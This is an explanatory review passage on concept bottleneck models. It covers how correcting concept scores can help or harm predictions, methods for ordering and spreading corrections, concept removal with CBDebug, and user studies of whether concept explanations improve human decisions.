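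Almudévar and colleagues object that the convention has no basis in probability theory, since it ignores how a concept's logits are distributed. When they corrected many concepts in standard models, the error sometimes rose, which they attribute to leakage. Their minimal model doesn't need percentiles, because training pulls each concept's value toward 3 or −3 and an intervention sets it to one of those numbers. With a weak or medium penalty on leakage, this model gained more from corrections than the others, as long as some concepts remained uncorrected. On AwA2, where all the models leaked little, corrections worked about equally well in all of them.

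Developers can also avoid logits. When Koh and colleagues used probabilities instead as inputs to the rule in their joint bird model, corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9 to 22.4 percent. Yes-or-no scores also need no conversion, but in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with such scores started out less accurate and improved slowly when only a few concepts were corrected.

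### Simulated corrections on knees and birds

In Koh and colleagues' experiments, a program entered the true concept labels, and no radiologist took part. For the knees, it corrected the concepts in a fixed order that the researchers had chosen using separate images. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the root-mean-square error of the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the entered values came from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues suggest that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. They add that only a study with people could establish this.

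The effect of corrections depended on how the model was trained. The independent model was slightly worse than the others before any correction and the best after all ten. Its rule had learned from true concept values, which are what a correction supplies. In a joint model with a very small concept penalty (λ = 0.01), entering the true values slightly increased the error. Corrections also helped less when the rule was a single linear layer than when it was a small network, although both versions had been about equally accurate beforehand. This is inconvenient, because a linear rule is easier to read, and Koh and colleagues couldn't explain it.

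For the birds, the program corrected attributes in groups, such as all the wing colors, and took the groups in random order. Accuracy improved substantially in the independent and sequential models, but only after the program had corrected several groups. The joint model that received logits did not benefit.

These bird results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, because the program never makes mistakes and enters the labels that all birds of a species share. Those 112 labels identify the species, so entering them gradually reveals the answer. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that correcting every concept reduced the error on CUB to zero. On SkinCon, a set of skin photographs that experts labeled with clinical signs, about 29 percent of the decisions were still wrong after every concept was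 corrected.

A model trained on shared labels can also need a false score to classify a bird correctly, so a user who enters the true score might make the decision worse. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that a model trained on the shared labels recognized a tern with white underparts when they were scored as black, but could miss it when they were correctly scored as white.

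Hidden parts cause a similar problem. A common practice is to enter 0 for any attribute that the photograph doesn't show. When Shin and colleagues did this on images for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, the error rose to more than seven times its starting value, because the zeros marked hidden attributes as absent. Koh and colleagues had avoided this by correcting only visible attributes.

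### Which concept to correct first

A radiologist has limited time, so the order of corrections matters. Shin and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which concept to correct next. The simplest picks the concept whose score is closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. On CUB, this method needed 12 corrections to halve the error, while random choice needed 43.

Uncertainty alone can waste her effort, however. If the rule gives calcification almost no weight, settling an uncertain calcification score won't change the grade. Another method therefore estimates how much a correction would move the prediction. Let ŷ be the current class probabilities, ŷ₀ the probabilities if concept i were set to 0, and ŷ₁ the probabilities if it were set to 1. The priority of concept i is

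sᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ),

where D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The model's own score ĉᵢ serves as the chance that the true value will turn out to be 1. This method did best on SkinCon among those that don't require knowing the true labels, though its advantage over random choice was smaller than on CUB. It has to run the rule about twice for each concept, which costs little next to an expert's time.

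Shin and colleagues also found that a fixed number of corrections reduces error more if people can make more of them on difficult images than on easy ones. But a good order of corrections doesn't fix a model that predicts worse when given true concept values. On SkinCon, corrections raised the average error of the sequential and joint models whatever the order.

*Measuring What Matters* considers models that decide the clear cases and leave the rest to people. It defines the work saved as the share of cases the model decides minus the average share of concepts that a person has to check. One of its test tasks is to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. The 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and the board is valid only if all 27 are true. If people check two of the 27 concepts on average and the model then decides 40 percent of the boards,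 the work saved is 0.40 − 2/27, or about 33 percent.

A few checks can also matter a lot in this task. If each of the 27 concept scores has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the model rejects 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24 percent, of the valid boards. The paper criticizes most experiments for using tasks in which corrections have no clear practical purpose. Of 123 papers it reviewed, 72 used CUB, which it counts among those tasks. Only six used the knee x-rays, which it does not count among them.

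### Spreading one correction to related concepts

If a birdwatcher corrects a model's prediction of breast color from brown to black, the predicted color of the underparts probably needs the same correction. An ordinary concept bottleneck model leaves the underparts unchanged, but several newer designs update them automatically. Some use a graph of causes and effects among the concepts, and others use an energy function that scores how well the concepts and the class fit together. Stochastic concept bottleneck models use a multivariate normal distribution, an approach that Marcou and colleagues extend.

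For each image, such a model predicts a mean logit μⱼ for every concept and a covariance Σᵢⱼ for every pair. When a person sets the logit of concept i to zᵢ, the mean of concept j moves to

μⱼ + (Σⱼᵢ / Σᵢᵢ)(zᵢ − μᵢ).

Suppose the model gives "bone spur" a logit of −1 and "narrowing" a logit of −0.5, so the probability of narrowing is 0.38. The spur logit has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with the narrowing logit. If the radiologist marks a spur as present and the model sets the spur logit to 2, an increase of 3, the narrowing logit rises by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to 1.3, and the probability of narrowing becomes 0.79.

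This saves effort when the concepts occur together in the patient. But if she has a spur without narrowing, the radiologist's correct entry turns a correct narrowing score into a wrong one. The model learns the covariances in training, and a penalty that keeps most of the direct links between concepts weak reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Marcou and colleagues include unnamed values in the same distribution as the concepts, to carry information that an incomplete concept list omits. In earlier designs, such values stayed fixed when someone corrected a concept, but here they change with the correction. Across several benchmarks with incomplete concept lists, their models were more accurate than competing models and still responded well to corrections.

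### How a true value can do harm

Unnamed values that stay fixed are at the center of the October 2026 study by Verghese and colleagues. They define intervention harm as the increase in a model's average error when someone replaces some of its concept scores with true values. Let S be the set of corrected concepts, R(S) the average loss after those corrections, and R(∅) the average loss before any. The harm is

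η(S) = R(S) − R(∅),

and correcting S is harmful if η(S) is greater than zero.

Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage don't rule out harm. Verghese and colleagues prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even if the unnamed values hold very nearly everything the concepts omit (the first condition) and each concept's own contribution stays exactly in its score (the second).

Their proof uses an artificial model that we can adapt to the knee. Suppose severity is 1 point for a bone spur plus 3 points for a cyst, and the concept list omits cysts. Each sign occurs in half the films, independently of the other. The model has a spur score, which is wrong on 1 percent of the films, and one unnamed value, z. This value is 0 if the spur score and the cyst agree (both present or both absent) and 1 if they differ. The rule can always determine from these two numbers whether there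 is a cyst, even when the spur score is wrong.

Consider a film with both a spur and a cyst, on which the model misses the spur.

| | Spur | z | Cyst, as the rule infers it | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 1 | – | 1 | 4 |
| Before the correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| After the correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Before the correction, z = 1 means that the cyst value is the opposite of the spur score, so there is a cyst. Once the radiologist enters the spur, the same z = 1 means that there is no cyst, and the prediction's error grows from 1 to 3. Over all films, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.09, so the harm is 0.08. If the cyst counts b points and the spur score is wrong with probability p, the harm is (b² − 1)p, which grows without limit as b increases. The shortfall in the first condition depends only on p and is 0.08 bits here.

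No one would design such a model, and training is unlikely to produce exactly this code. The theorem shows that harm is possible even when both conditions hold, not that it is common. Espinosa Zarlenga, who also co-wrote the new study, had already pointed out that conditions on the scores and unnamed values alone can't guarantee useful corrections, because the outcome also depends on the rule.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

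With a long concept list, a user will probably check a few scores and leave the rest. Correcting only some of the wrong scores can make a correct decision wrong, even with a plain weighted average and no leakage. Suppose a film's true scores are 0.9 for narrowing, 0.5 for spurs and 0.5 for calcification. With equal weights, the average is 0.63, which counts as severe at a cut-off of 0.6. The model underrates narrowing at 0.6 and overrates spurs at 0.8, but the two errors cancel and its average is also 0.63. If the radiologist corrects only the spurs score, the average falls to 0.53 and the film no longer counts as severe. Correcting the narrowing score as well restores the right decision.

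Verghese and colleagues define harm by averages over many cases, so a model can be harmless by their definition and still fail on a film like this one. They distinguish endpoint harm, which remains after someone has corrected every listed concept, from partial harm, which occurs when only some of them have been corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga's training penalty covers only endpoint harm.

They therefore add a penalty for each step in the wrong direction. Training picks a random set S of concepts to correct, then corrects one more concept i and compares the losses ℓ before and after:

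L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S)).

The penalty is zero if the extra correction helps or makes no difference. The penalty can change the rule and the unnamed values but not the concept scores, because otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by making its scores less accurate.

In a simulation with five named concepts, the researchers checked all 120 orders of correction. Without either penalty, 84 percent of the orders were harmful. Harm after full correction grew as the omitted concepts became more important to the task. Adding the new penalty to the endpoint penalty reduced the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7 percent.

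The test on CUB used workers' labels for each photograph instead of the shared species labels. Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 lists of 50 attributes each and trained three models per list, each with 32 unnamed values. They corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without either penalty, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With the endpoint penalty, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2 percent of the orders still passed through a harmful state. Adding the new penalty cut that share to 51.4 percent and the largest partial harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before corrections was about 78 percent in all three cases.

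The 91.2 percent figure overstates the harm because any increase in average loss above 0.00000001 counted as harmful. Even an increase of 0.0054 lowers the probability assigned to the correct species by only about half a percent of its value, on geometric average. With the endpoint penalty, correcting all 50 attributes raised that probability by about 0.2 percent of its value, so the corrections were harmless but nearly useless. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, full correction on CUB removed every error. Their models had no unnamed values, and their corrections supplied a label pattern that identifies the species. Most of the impressive gains on CUB may depend on such labels.

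Another limitation, which the study acknowledges, is that it corrects concepts in random order. A real user would choose which concepts to check, and some of the sampled combinations of corrected and uncorrected concepts may be implausible.

### Deleting a concept and retraining

Correcting scores one film at a time doesn't help much if the model makes the same mistake on every film. If its severity grades depend on a concept that has nothing to do with arthritis, the radiologist may want to remove the concept. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, studied how to do this in image models that had learned to rely on misleading backgrounds.

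Deleting a concept can fail because the remaining scores may carry the same information. Many models compute each score as the dot product of the image's vector and a concept vector. Suppose the vector for "beach" is half the vector for "water" plus half the vector for "sand." If the user deletes "beach" and the developer retrains the rule, the new rule can make up for the lost score exactly by adding half of its old weight to each of the other two. Every decision can then stay the same, even though "beach" no longer appears in the explanation. Without retraining, a rule that relied almost entirely on the deleted concepts may have too little information left to classify images well.

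Both problems appeared on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds on misleading backgrounds. Six people inspected the concepts used by two kinds of model and marked those they considered irrelevant. One was a post-hoc model with about 10 to 30 phrases, and the other was PIP-Net, which compares parts of an image with 100 to 200 typical patches it has learned. Enouen and Galhotra then deleted the marked phrases from the post-hoc model and retrained it in the ordinary way. Before the deletion, the leading concepts for water birds included "beach," "sea," "harbor" and "lake." After retraining, they included "water." For land birds, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree."

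Their own method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. The old model first scores every training image on the marked concepts. A small classifier then learns to tell the real pairs of scores and classes from pairs in which the classes have been shuffled. If η is the probability it gives to "shuffled," the image gets the weight

u = η / (1 − η).

CBDebug gives a low weight to images that are typical of the real data, such as a water bird on a beach, and a high weight to atypical ones, such as a water bird on grass. It also blends pictures of the unwanted concepts into some of the low-weight images, for example by adding bamboo to a water bird on water. After the model is retrained on these data, the background predicts the class much less reliably.

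The table gives accuracy on the group of images where each model does worst. MetaShift is another dataset with misleading contexts.

| Treatment | PIP-Net, Waterbirds (%) | PIP-Net, MetaShift (%) | Post-hoc, Waterbirds (%) | Post-hoc, MetaShift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Deletion only | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
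| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly and made the post-hoc model much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the post-hoc model's short list of concepts had made it rely on the background and neglect useful concepts. In *CHOQOLATE*, deletion without retraining helped considerably on Waterbirds, so the outcome seems to depend on the model and on which concepts remain in its list. CBDebug had the best average in all four columns, though the post-hoc results on Waterbirds varied by about 16 points between sessions.

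A language model can also mark the unwanted concepts. On CelebA, where gender is a misleading clue to hair color, CBDebug with this automatic feedback raised the worst group's accuracy from 8.7 to 51.3 percent but lowered average accuracy from 76.2 to 68.7 percent. The method depends on somebody recognizing the unwanted concept by its name or its typical images, so it can't remove a misleading clue hidden inside a score with a legitimate-sounding name such as "hooked beak."

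### Why was the score wrong?

A correction that improves the grade shows that the rule uses the spur score in a sensible direction. This matters because a model might display concepts but decide by other means. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) strengthens the test by entering wrong values as well as right ones. If a decision depends on a concept, right values should improve it and wrong values should make it worse. On CUB, a concept embedding model gained less from true values than a standard concept bottleneck model did, as one would expect if its decisions depend partly on its vectors. The paper treats such results as a measure of how responsive a model is to changed values, not as a direct measure of leakage.

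*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) intervenes by raising the scores of concepts that are present in an image. This might help merely because some scores go up, so a control raises the same number of scores per image but shuffles which concepts they belong to. The benefit depended on the match between concept names and scores.

Neither test examines how the concept predictor g arrived at its scores. Once every score is corrected, the rule of an independently trained model receives only true labels, so its accuracy would be the same if g had produced random numbers. Entering true values also improved the decisions of Espinosa Zarlenga's ordinary network, even though he had never trained its 22 chosen units to predict the concepts.

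A radiologist may therefore correct a spur score and see the grade improve without learning that the wrong score came from a marking on the film. The next film from the same machine can get the same wrong score, and she will have to notice the error again.

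## Do people decide better with such a classifier?

A radiologist can correct a wrong spur score only if she notices that it is wrong, and simulated corrections leave out this step. Studies with people are rarer. Some measure whether people like an explanation, others whether people can predict what the model will do, and only a few whether people make better decisions with the concepts than without them. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. A radiologist may find a list of signs convincing, and even predict from it which grade the model will give, but still accept a wrong grade that she would have avoided on her own.

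### Do people like the explanation?

Ratings are the easiest evidence to collect. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) showed people a photograph, its correct class, and the predictions of two concept models, each with the five concepts that had contributed most. People chose the more useful explanation or called the two equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of the 900 pairs, and most of the raters were students. All three agreed on only 31 percent of the pairs, and 12 percent had no majority for either model or for a tie.

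To rate new models without new volunteers, Karadag and colleagues use five small language models that accept images. Each gives an explanation a score s from 1 to 9, and the benchmark converts the sum to a scale from 0 to 1:

q = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ − 5) / 40.

When most people preferred one explanation, these scores matched their preference 70.7 percent of the time (guessing would give 50 percent). Agreement rose to 83.3 percent when people were unanimous and fell to 56.9 percent when ties were included (guessing would give about 35 percent). These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Karadag and colleagues tried several scoring methods and chose this one for its agreement with the same human judgments.

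A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its rating. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the most accurate of five concept models classified 84 percent of the images correctly but had the lowest rating, 0.37. The model with the highest rating, 0.74, classified 75 percent correctly.

Neither the people nor the language models could see how the model made a prediction, so a model that merely looked up a species' usual attributes could get excellent ratings. Karadag and colleagues warn that a high rank doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. The raters also knew the correct class, so they had no decision to make. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that users found their model's concepts more interpretable than those of earlier methods, but this finding has the same limit.

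### Can people predict the model?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable rule leads to better judgments. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. The two-input and eight-input models made the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behavior came from the presentation. Because the inputs were plain facts, the experiments tested the aggregation rule without relying on doubtful concept scores.

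In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input model. On ordinary apartments, following it more closely would have helped, because the model alone was more accurate than people using it. People who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the predictions and also made the least accurate price estimates.

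Visible weights also made some mistakes harder to catch. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the weights corrected this error less than people who didn't. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among people warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights drew attention away from the apartment. They suggest that professionals make their own judgment first and see the weights only on request.

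People also make more mistakes in working out a model's result as the number of operations rises. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) found this in a study with 1,000 participants, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*.

People who use concepts to make a decision may also have to judge whether each concept is present. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave 125 online workers photographs of scenes and lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants marked the concepts they saw, and a program used fixed weights to turn the marks into totals for four possible classes. The researchers picked images for which correct marks would always give the class the model had predicted. Another group saw only example images for each class instead of concepts, and guessed the model's prediction from those.

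| Explanation | Concepts recognized (%) | Model's class found (%) | Median time per image (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 64.8 | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| Example images | – | 60.0 | 11.6 |

Even with eight concepts, people's marks led to the wrong class about a third of the time. Real corrections may therefore help less than simulated ones. The concepts were also barely more useful than the example images and took longer.

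Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82 percent of their participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 percent chose 64. The limit is therefore based mostly on stated preferences. Participants' recognition of concepts had already dropped by 11 points between 8 and 16 concepts, while their success at identifying the class the model predicted hardly changed between 8 and 32. Still, the 112 attributes usually used with CUB are far more than most participants wanted.

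### Phishing emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* reports two experiments that measured decisions directly, with 705 participants in total. In one, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, they distinguished Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or to see the model's predicted class, the class and its concepts, or the class and concepts that they could switch on and off.

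Each model used six concepts, three for each class. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request," and the bird concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat." Each participant classified ten items without being told the right answers. The model was right on eight of the ten, so a participant who always accepted its prediction would score 80 percent.

| Support | Emails correct (%) | Birds correct (%) |
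|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Predicted class | 81 | 79 |
| Class and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Class and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

For emails, people did significantly better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, but the three did not differ significantly from one another. For birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone. Neither of these groups did significantly better than the group that saw only the predicted class, so the concepts may not explain the improvement.

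The groups with concepts also had an advantage that didn't depend on the model's scores. Their instructions listed the six bird features, with pictures, and named the species each one suggests. The other groups saw only three example photographs of each species. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from this checklist. Testing a group that had the checklist but no model would have shown how much.

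### When the model was wrong

Concepts are supposed to help people notice a bad prediction. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 percent of the time, significantly more than the 55 percent for people who saw only the predicted class. But the people with concepts did not do significantly better than people working alone, so the concepts may only have offset the harm of a wrong suggestion. Editable concepts brought no significant improvement over showing only the class.

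For birds, even this benefit was missing. When the model was right, people with any kind of support clearly did better than people working alone, answering 85 to 90 percent correctly instead of 74 percent. When it was wrong, people who could edit the concepts got 60 percent right. The published averages imply roughly 70 percent for people working alone, 55 percent for those who saw only the class, and 50 percent for those who saw fixed concepts. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but there is no sign that seeing the concepts protected anyone from the model's mistakes.

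The bird model's concept scores were unreliable. The detector behind "crested head" was trained on CUB's label "brown crown," and it found the feature in only 30 percent of the test images that had that label. In an exploratory analysis, participants who could not edit the concepts tended to reject correct predictions more often when more of the displayed concepts were wrong, but those who could edit them showed no such tendency. The effect was small, but it suggests that people judge a prediction partly by the concepts shown with it.

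### The people who edited

Participants were more likely to change wrong concepts than correct ones. In the bird experiment, they changed 33 percent of the wrong concepts and 5 percent of the correct ones. In the email experiment, the figures were 22 and 9 percent. But in both experiments, about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did.

When the researchers left out people who made no edits, accuracy on birds in the editable group rose to 86 percent, significantly above the 79 percent accuracy of people who saw only the class. But the people who edited may simply have been more careful. The researchers acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole result, because leaving out the non-editors made no comparable difference for emails. That answer is only partly convincing, since care may matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

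Judging from the averages, people who never edited got about 77 percent of the birds right. The group with fixed concepts saw the same kind of display and averaged 82 percent, so the people who never edited were probably less attentive or less skilled. It is fairer to compare everyone in the two assigned groups, where accuracy was 82 percent without the option to edit and 83 percent with it. If all of that gain went to the 65 percent who edited, editing helped them by about 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.

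The researchers also excluded 38 percent of participants from the bird experiment, mostly for failing attention checks, and the group working alone had by far the most failures. The people who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the benefit of support look smaller than it was. The results were the same for the first 400 recruits, whom the researchers had assigned entirely at random.

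Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between participants who edited concepts and those who saw only the class. In both experiments, however, those who edited concepts were less inclined to agree that the model outperforms a human novice.

### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Online volunteers may use concepts differently from specialists. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) recruited 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each classified ten photographs as melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model scored 22 clinical concepts and was right on seven of the ten photographs. All the experts could change the scores with sliders, and some also saw saliency maps.

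The experts classified 78 percent of the photographs correctly. Those who saw saliency maps got 82 percent right and those who didn't got 75 percent, but the difference was not significant in such a small sample. No experts worked without the classifier or saw only its predicted class, so we can't tell from the study whether the concepts helped them.

Seven of the 12 experts changed at least one score. They agreed with the model's original prediction on 66 percent of the photographs where they changed scores and on 82 percent of the others. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing scores helped the experts avoid trusting a model that was only 70 percent accurate. But the experts may have changed scores because they already doubted the prediction.

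The edits usually made the concept scores more accurate, but the model's predictions mostly stayed as good as before or got worse. Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections, in contrast, usually improved predictions. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model weighs concepts differently from people. Another reason may be that about half of the experts' edits were experiments, such as moving a slider partway or changing the same score twice, rather than corrections.

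In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves based on concepts such as the total of the player's cards. Players who saw the concepts chose the best move more often than players who saw only the suggestion (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test), but this benefit is uncertain because each group had only 13 players and Furby and colleagues ran several such tests. Players who edited concepts did not do significantly better than those who didn't. Satisfaction hardly depended on the explanation. Among people using the more accurate model, the average rating was 0.78 out of 1 for those who saw concepts but couldn't edit them, and 0.74 for those who saw no explanation.

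### When do concepts help?

The researchers who ran the email and bird experiments think concepts help most when people find the task hard, can easily check the concepts, and actively use the model. The bird task met the first two conditions better than the email task. Participants gave the highest confidence rating to only 12 percent of their bird decisions, compared with 25 percent of their email decisions, so they had more reason to want help with the birds. The bird concepts were also easier to check. When two of the researchers independently labeled the concepts, they initially agreed on 90 percent of the bird labels and 74 percent of the email labels.

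Comparing two tasks can't show which condition mattered, because the email and bird tasks differ in many other ways. The evidence that active use matters is weaker still, because participants chose whether to edit. An editing feature probably does nothing for the third of users who ignore it, but these results don't show that persuading them to use it would improve their decisions.

A radiologist can check the signs in a knee x-ray, but she may already grade most films confidently and so need less help. A randomized trial could show whether the concepts improve her grading, if it included enough films that the model gets wrong.
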